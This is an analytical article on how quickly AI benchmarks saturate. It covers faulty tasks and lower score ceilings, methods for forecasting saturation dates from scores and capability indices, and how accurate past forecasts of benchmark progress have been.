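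The time scores take to rise from 50% to 90% is a fairer comparison, because it ignores how hard the benchmark was at launch. This took 24 months on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, where scores started above 50%. Scores on GPQA Diamond passed 50% in mid-2024 and took another 17 months to reach 90%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-1 passed 50% in December 2024 and took 16 and 12 more months, respectively. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 50% in December 2025 and took at most nine more months.

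Censoring also affects this apparent acceleration, because a benchmark that passed 50% in late 2025 can have finished by now only if it did so quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is so far a counterexample to the acceleration. Its best score without tools rose only from 56.8% in April 2026 to 60.9% by September.

Better evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Epoch AI finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. If models must gain 12 points on the index to raise their score on a benchmark from 50% to 90%, that would take 18 months at the old pace and just under 10 at the new one.

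Epoch AI's fitted score curves suggest that a benchmark's lifespan also depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. So I think lifespans are probably shortening for benchmarks with the same spread of difficulty, but a builder can partly offset the shortening by including tasks with a wider spread.

The top model on the index also changes much more often than it used to. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

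I wouldn't put much weight on the seven-week figure, because some of these changes in the lead are smaller than the measurement error. In Epoch AI's data, o3-pro took the lead from o3 by 0.45 points, with a 90% interval more than five points wide. To rank the leading models, benchmark builders now have to detect smaller differences between models released closer together.

Some organisers replace a benchmark before it saturates. In June 2026 the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, was 88.0%. By September OpenAI was reporting scores on version 4.0, where the best was 57.9%. The benchmark kept its name while its tasks changed, so a chart that combined scores from different versions would make models appear to get worse.

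### How SWE-bench Verified ended

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to address flaws in the original SWE-bench, from 2023. Some of the original's tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its task descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks in the audit described earlier, which OpenAI had picked by running its o3 model 64 times. The 82 tasks with serious faults fall into three groups:

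- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the description never gave. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only the tasks its model had trouble with, so it would have missed overly lenient tests on tasks that models usually pass. The true number of faulty tasks may well be higher than 82.

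The other problem was exposure to the benchmark during training. OpenAI tested what models remembered by having GPT-5 question them, with 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so a judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so we don't know how many points exposure added to scores.

On 23 February 2026, 18 months after releasing the benchmark, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting scores, with 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

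Those scores are hard to reconcile with the audit, which implied a ceiling of about 84%. At 95.5%, Mythos 5 failed about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the fixes, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. We can't tell from the total score which of these happened, and that is a good reason to stop using it.

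OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

### Wrong answer keys and lower ceilings

If a benchmark marks the right answer wrong on a fraction e of its questions, a model that is always right scores 1 − e. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling at around 93.5%. The true ceiling could be slightly higher, because a model can still pick the expected answer to a badly worded question. Krakauer's curve for MMLU levels off at 94%, close to this estimate, although he fitted it to only seven points.

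The problem could be much worse for Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with published research. If that is right, a perfect model would score about 71% on those questions. The ceiling for the whole exam would also be about 71% if wrong answers were as common in the rest of it, but nobody has shown that they are.

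The three best scores with tools in Vellum and R&D World are 65.0%, 64.7% and 64.5%. Vellum found similar bunching among the three models it compared, and treats the wider gaps without tools as more informative. The scores could be bunching because of a low ceiling or an ordinary slowdown in progress, and only an audit of the remaining questions could show which. If the ceiling is near 71%, no model will legitimately reach 90%, and a survival analysis would keep counting the exam as alive long after it had stopped being useful.

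Faults can also raise scores. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks broken. For 9.4% of tasks, the main fault was a test so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The faults in the other 24.7% mostly lower scores, which suggests a ceiling of about 75% for a model that does exactly what the task descriptions say. The best score is 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least about 5% of all tasks despite faults that should have made it fail. As with SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling from an audit applies only to a model that can't guess or recall what the tests require.

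## How is a saturation date forecast from past scores?

The simplest way to forecast when a benchmark will saturate is to fit an S-shaped curve to its best scores so far and read off the date when it reaches, say, 90%. This works poorly for a new benchmark, which has few scores, most of them near zero. A better method pools results from many benchmarks to estimate how fast models are improving, then calculates how long a given rise in score should take. Under plausible assumptions, the best models take about two years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark and about ten months to go from 60% to 90%.

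### Fitting a curve to one benchmark

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic:

score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises. A forecaster finds the values that bring the curve closest to the past record scores, then extends the curve into the future.

Krakauer fitted a logistic, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to scores on five benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is S-shaped like a logistic, but it is steepest at 37% of its ceiling instead of 50% and takes longer to level off. The table shows each shape's AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of less than about 2 is weak evidence. MATH is a set of competition problems.

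| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

By AIC, an S-curve is clearly better than a line only on GPQA Diamond, and the line is clearly better on MATH. The AIC values of the two S-curves never differ by more than 1.3. Plain AIC also penalises complicated curves too little when there are so few points. On MMLU, the standard small-sample correction would add at least 17 more to the logistic's AIC than to the line's, so the line would be chosen instead. A line can fit well while scores are in the middle of their rise, but it can't be right for long because it eventually passes 100%.

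The choice of curve affects the forecast even when the data can't show which one fits better. If a logistic and a Gompertz curve both level off at 100% and have the same slope at 50%, the Gompertz curve takes 19% longer to rise from 50% to 90% and 28% longer to rise from 50% to 99%.

Forecasts are least reliable before scores reach the steep part of the curve, a point that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, credit to a 2024 study by David Owen. This is because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt). Early scores can determine the growth rate k and the product L·e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ separately.

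Even k is hard to estimate at that stage. Suppose the best model solves 1 task out of 200, and a year later the best model solves 3. If the ceiling is 100%, the extended curve reaches 50% after another 3.8 years. If the earlier model had solved 2 tasks instead of 1, it would take another 10.2 years. One task hardly matters in the middle of the curve. If the best score rose from 100 tasks to 140 in a year, changing the 100 to 101 would move the forecast date for reaching 90% by only two weeks.

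### Item response theory

Pooling benchmarks requires a common scale for how able models are and how hard tests are. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, provides one. In its two-parameter form, as Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, set it out, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

p = σ(d(θ − z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

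θ is the test-taker's ability and z is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination d sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The one-parameter form leaves d out, so the chance rises equally sharply for every question.

A benchmark's score is the average of these curves over all its questions, so its shape depends on how their difficulties are spread. If every question has d = 8 and a difficulty of 2, the score goes from 10% to 90% as ability rises by 0.55. If instead half the questions have a difficulty of 1.5 and half have 2.5, the same rise in score takes 1.35 units of ability. In the middle of that rise, the score increases only from 48% to 52% while ability rises by about a quarter of a unit. A forecaster who sees only the scores could easily mistake this plateau for a ceiling.

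Truong and colleagues estimate the question parameters once, using results from models already tested. After that, 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark are enough to place a new model on the scale. They tested this on 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. However, the method needs each model's result on each question, and for many benchmarks only total scores are public.

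### Putting whole benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues therefore applied the same formula to total scores:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope a is higher when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

The team fitted this formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. But every model had scores on at least four benchmarks, so models with no benchmark in common are linked through other models.

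Different scales fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between C and D. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65.

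The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula in different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capabilities of models that led the field on release. The leaders gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so steady growth is not built into it. The roughly straight line is therefore a finding, and it is the main reason to take an extrapolation seriously.

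### From a score to a date

The function logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) undoes σ. Applying it to both sides of the formula gives the capability a model needs for a score of s:

C = D + logit(s) / a

Going from a score of s₁ to a score of s₂ therefore takes a capability gain of (logit(s₂) − logit(s₁)) / a. If the best models gain g units a year, the time needed is

T = (logit(s₂) − logit(s₁)) / (a × g)

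The difficulty D cancels, so a forecaster who knows the current best score needs only the slope and the growth rate. The result is the same logistic curve as before, with k equal to a × g, but the estimates come from much more data. The growth rate is estimated from leading models' results on all the benchmarks, and the slope from every model that took the test, including those that never held the record.

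If the slope a is 4, growth of 0.55 units a year makes a × g equal to 2.2. The logits of 10% and 90% are −2.20 and 2.20, so a score takes 4.39 / 2.2 = 2.0 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The logit of 60% is 0.41, so rising from 60% to 90% takes 1.79 / 2.2 = 0.81 years, or about 10 months. Using the two ends of the growth interval instead of 0.55 gives a range of 8 to 12 months.

The last few points take disproportionately long. Going from 90% to 95% takes 4 months, and going from 95% to 99% takes another 9. Two forecasters can agree on every other input and still give different saturation dates if they choose different thresholds.

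The slope matters about as much as the growth rate. The table shows the months needed to go from 60% to 90%.

| Slope a | Growth 0.45 | Growth 0.55 | Growth 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

A slope of 4 looks reasonable for real benchmarks. Epoch AI lists index values alongside scores on three mathematics benchmarks, and two well-separated models are enough for a rough estimate of each slope. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. The logits of those scores differ by 4.49, and dividing by the 0.84 units between the models gives a slope of 5.3. The same two models scored 1% and 25% on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, which gives a slope of 4.2. On GSM8K, the scores of Llama 2-7B and GPT-4 give a slope of 3.5. The FrontierMath estimate is the least certain, because a score that rounds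 to 1% could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the slope between 3.7 and 5.0.

FrontierMath also offers a partial check on the formula. With a slope of 4.2 and growth of 0.55, the formula predicts that the best score will rise from GPT-5's 27% in August 2025 to 90% in late December 2026. OpenAI's September result on the revised Tier 4 suggests that the best models reached 90% more than three months early, though the revision may explain some of the difference, because repairing faulty problems raises scores.

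### Ceilings and floors

The formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. If faulty tasks hold the ceiling at L, and guessing earns a score of f, the forecaster should first rescale each score:

u = (s − f) / (L − f)

and then use u in place of s.

For example, a benchmark might have a ceiling of 90%, no credit for guessing and a best score of 60%. A forecaster who ignores the ceiling expects a score of 90% in ten months, but a model can reach that only by solving every sound task. After rescaling, the current score is 66.7% of what is attainable, and the best models will reach nine-tenths of what is attainable, a raw score of 81%, in about 8 months. The benchmark therefore saturates slightly sooner than the naive forecast implies, while its published score still seems to leave room for improvement. For a raw score of 85%, accounting for the ceiling moves the forecast from 7 months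 away to nearly 12.

Guessing has a smaller effect on the forecast. On a four-option multiple-choice test with a ceiling of 100%, rescaling scores to account for the 25% expected from guessing increases the forecast time between scores of 60% and 90% from 10 months to 11.

### Putting a range on the date

The growth interval of 0.45 to 0.67 covers only uncertainty about the average trend. Leading models can also land above or below the trend, so the range of forecast dates should be wider than this interval alone implies. To estimate this scatter for the index, Epoch AI fits a line to the 13 reasoning models that led on release from September 2024 to June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, or about 0.59 of Ho and colleagues' units. Epoch AI then repeats the fit on 500 resampled versions of the data and adds the scatter of models around the line to get a band that should contain the next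 leading model 90% of the time.

The band gives a range of dates for reaching any index value. Suppose a model needs an index value of 170 to score 90% on some benchmark. The central line reaches 170 at the start of January 2027. The upper edge of the band reaches it in mid-August 2026, and the lower edge, at its current slope, in about April 2027. The range is about eight months wide, not counting any error in the benchmark's own curve.

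GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two strong models released shortly after the last one in the fit, each scored about 2 points below the line. Both scores were inside the band, although neither model took the lead. This is mildly reassuring, but a two-month test is only weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### What can make the forecast wrong

**The growth rate depends on the period.** Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.55 units a year from data since 2023. Including earlier models lowered the estimate to 0.42, which is outside the original interval. At that rate, with a slope of 4, going from 60% to 90% would take 13 months. Growth can also change after the forecast. A line they fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

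**An S-curve may be the wrong shape.** Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-curve, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. But the two shapes give quite different dates. In the example, the S-curve takes 10 months to go from 60% to 90%, while a line as steep as the middle of that curve would take 6.5 months. The S-curve is more realistic near the top, because the hardest tasks usually take models longest to solve, but the data don't show this clearly.

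**A single number can't fully describe a model's capability.** In Ho and colleagues' results, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A coding benchmark could therefore saturate earlier than forecast because one company concentrates on coding, even if no model's overall capability is ahead of trend. Specialised models are the extreme case, and Epoch AI warns that they may have a low index value despite being very good in their own field.

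Krakauer's results suggest that the problem may be growing. A single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so the drop may not be real. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor still explained 90%.

Ho and colleagues suggest extrapolating a benchmark's own scores when its results depend heavily on a particular skill. That seems right if the benchmark has enough scores in the steep part of its curve. A new coding benchmark will not have them, so the best option may be to use a growth rate estimated from coding benchmarks alone. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

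Most models score near zero on new benchmarks, which gives the fit little information, and Ho and colleagues think it tends to overestimate these benchmarks' difficulty. An overestimate of 0.2 units would make a forecast that starts from D more than four months too late. Starting from the current best score avoids this error, but the slope is also poorly known until some models do well.

**Published scores may be selective.** Developers choose which results to announce, and flattering scores make a benchmark look closer to saturation than it is. Ho and colleagues estimated model capabilities separately from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and from benchmarks that none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to just under three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks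 the test could easily have missed a real bias of that size.

**Benchmarks change version.** *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems' results on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement on the old version corresponded to one about 21% larger on the new version. A forecaster who joined the two series end to end would mistake part of that change in the test for faster progress.

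### Predicting scores from compute

Another approach predicts scores from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, the logit of the score often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. But different families get very different scores from the same compute, and each family has only a few models to fit.

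Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by relating compute to capability, and capability to score. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models, to reduce each model's results to a few numbers. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, though some families reached higher capability with the same compute.

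They then fitted an S-curve to predict scores on harder tests from the components. They report that a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. By testing 10 to 20 existing models, someone building a benchmark can estimate how capable a future model must be to do well on it, but not when such a model will exist.

Turning compute into a date also requires forecasting how fast training compute will grow and how fast developers will learn to use it better. Ho and colleagues estimate that better use of compute would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed, which is more than half of the overall 0.55. But the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, which adds a lot of uncertainty to a compute-based forecast.

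The more basic obstacle is that companies no longer publish compute figures, so compute is now mostly guesswork for the models most likely to saturate a benchmark. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

### How well release dates have worked

Release dates are public, and they reflect both growth in compute and better methods. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether dates could replace compute. They compared six ways to predict a benchmark score. Two predicted it directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a capability measure, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models'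 answers.

The team fitted each route to older models' scores and used it to predict the scores of newer ones, covering 38 models and six benchmarks in total. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

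Release date gave better forecasts than compute on both two-step routes, and slightly worse ones on the direct route. There were few record-setting models, so small differences in the table mean little. Some test periods were only two months long, and errors a year or more ahead could be much larger.

With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55, an error of 9.5 points amounts to about two months of progress for a benchmark at 60% and about six months for one at 85%, where the curve is flatter.

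For their dated forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. They used Elo because nearly all leading models had public ratings. In February 2025 they predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 87% in January 2026, but the best published score was still 80.9% in late February 2026. They expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026.

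The forecast was good for one made more than a year ahead, though probably lucky. Scores stalled around 80% and then jumped, which the smooth curve did not predict. The forecast also assumed a ceiling of 100%, but the real ceiling may be lower because some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

The forecast also depended heavily on the agent program used to run the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' simple program and 62.2% with the best public one. The same method, using only results from the simple program, predicted that models would reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years later. A forecast date therefore means little unless it specifies how people will run the models.

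When data are scarcer, even a careful forecast may be too imprecise to plan around. Pimpale and colleagues used METR's scores for eight leading models to forecast progress on RE-Bench, which tests models on machine-learning research tasks. Their central forecast was that models would match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

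## How accurate have forecasts of benchmark scores been?

Forecasters have usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. The most accurate large set of forecasts comes from a survey at the start of 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of that year were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and missed by 7 to 20 percentage points on the other three. Models reached the forecast scores within about six months of the expected date. Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been much too low.

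### The early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best model scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their forecast was more accurate for a video benchmark, and they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

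The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began. Forecasters predicted that it would be 12.7% on the day their forecasts were checked, and they did not expect 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50% three years early, in a result published that same day. If Google had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

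Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but that doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid for forecasts from Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group that had no such limit. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which did well. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH outcome of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU.

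### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about what AI could do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

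| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50%. Steinhardt attributes this low forecast to their not knowing about the Minerva result.

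### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents could forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The benchmarks included Cybench, which has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use. They also included RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

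| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so the reasons for the misses are partly guesswork. On Cybench, many expected developers to keep quiet about high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Others called the tasks hard without extrapolating from past results. The organisers also gave respondents a starting score that was too low. They said the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

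Models can do many OSWorld tasks without using the graphical interface, but the respondents who gave low forecasts tended to think the benchmark required visual skills that language models lacked. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

Respondents forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores argued that developers were optimising for the benchmark and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI's analyst found these arguments sound and had no clear explanation for why scores fell short of the forecasts. Faulty tasks may have contributed, but they can't have capped scores at 81%, because models passed 90% a few months later.

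The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because its accurate combined median came from mixing forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, with a reported score of about 24%, far above the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among responses from before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those from after it.

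Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The share of ranges that did contain it was 87% on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average was 81%, very close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. However, the hundreds of ranges all covered the same five outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of calibration than hundreds of forecasts of different outcomes would be.

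### Converting score errors into time

Someone planning a new benchmark needs to know how many months off a forecast was, and an error in percentage points doesn't show this directly. Taking the logit of the scores turns an S-curve into a straight line, which allows a rough conversion from points to months.

On Cybench, the starting score of 35%, the forecast of 62% and the actual score of 82% have logits of −0.62, 0.49 and 1.52. Respondents therefore expected a gain of 1.11 logits over the year, and the actual gain was 2.14, or 1.9 times as much. If the logit had risen at a steady pace, models would have passed 62% after 1.11 / 2.14 = 0.52 years, about six months earlier than forecast.

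The calculation is the same for all five benchmarks in the table, except that each RE-Bench score is first divided by 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks.

| Benchmark | Actual progress ÷ expected progress | When models reached the forecast score, at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.9 | 6 months early |
| OSWorld | 1.4 | 3 months early |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | Under 1 month early |
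| FrontierMath | 1.0 | On time |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.7 | 5 months late |

If Cybench respondents had known that the best score was 45% and had expected the same gain in logits, they would have forecast 71%. Nearly half of their 20-point miss therefore came from starting at the wrong score, and the rest came from underestimating progress during the year.

On SWE-bench Verified, the measured pace of progress depends on the starting score. The organisers started from 55%. OpenAI had reported about 72% for o3, but they didn't count it because o3 had five attempts at each task. From 55%, the expected gain in log-odds was 1.79 and the actual gain was 1.24, so reaching the forecast 88% at that pace would take 17 months. From 72%, models made only about half of the expected progress, and reaching 88% would take 25 months.

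The best published score was still 80.9% in late February 2026, then rose to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Models therefore passed 88% two to four months late, which is sooner than either calculation suggests.

The same conversion makes the 2022 tournament look considerably worse. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8%. If the logit of the best score rose steadily from Minerva's 50% to 94.8%, models passed 80% around early September 2023, almost 16 months before the end of 2024. The Metaculus crowd's final forecast was 95%, but people could update it until the day the question resolved, so it is weak evidence of how well they could forecast a year ahead.

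### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts until 25 January, and the questions resolve at the end of December. One question is how fast METR's time horizon is doubling. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a betting market that copies this question, put the probability of a doubling time under four months at slightly more than half. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was a little over six months.

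Several other forecasts for 2026 have already failed. In January, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, published her predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon at 50% success was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year.

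By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The new estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. She raised her guess partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

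It may never be clear whether Cotra's new forecast was right. She doubted that METR could build suitable tasks quickly enough, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Cotra also forecast a score of about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Measured in logits, scores rose about two and a half times as fast as she expected, although repairs to faulty problems may account for some of the rise. Her forecast of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks much more accurate, because the trend line described in the previous section reaches 169 in early December 2026.

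Todd's own forecasts, from the second half of 2025, were further off. Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of the problems. A commenter on the post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

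Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the year-end forecast.

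Progress has been less uneven outside benchmarks. In August, Cotra reviewed ten predictions about practical tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that milestones were still arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while video and event planning were roughly on track.

### Are one-year forecasts more accurate?

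Forecasts can be inaccurate even at short range. The miss on MATH in 2022 came at a range of ten months. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those under a year ahead. It covered economic and publishing questions as well as benchmarks, but it too found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress.

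A shorter range does limit how late a forecast can be. Models can't reach a forecast score before someone makes the forecast, so a one-year forecast can be at most a year too late. Longer-range forecasts can miss by more, and those of 50% on MATH by 2025 and 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 were too late by three and five years. Anyone planning a replacement benchmark therefore has good reason to update the forecast every few months, starting with a check of the current best score.

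### Does extrapolation beat judgement?

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Simple rules work well for such questions, but assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

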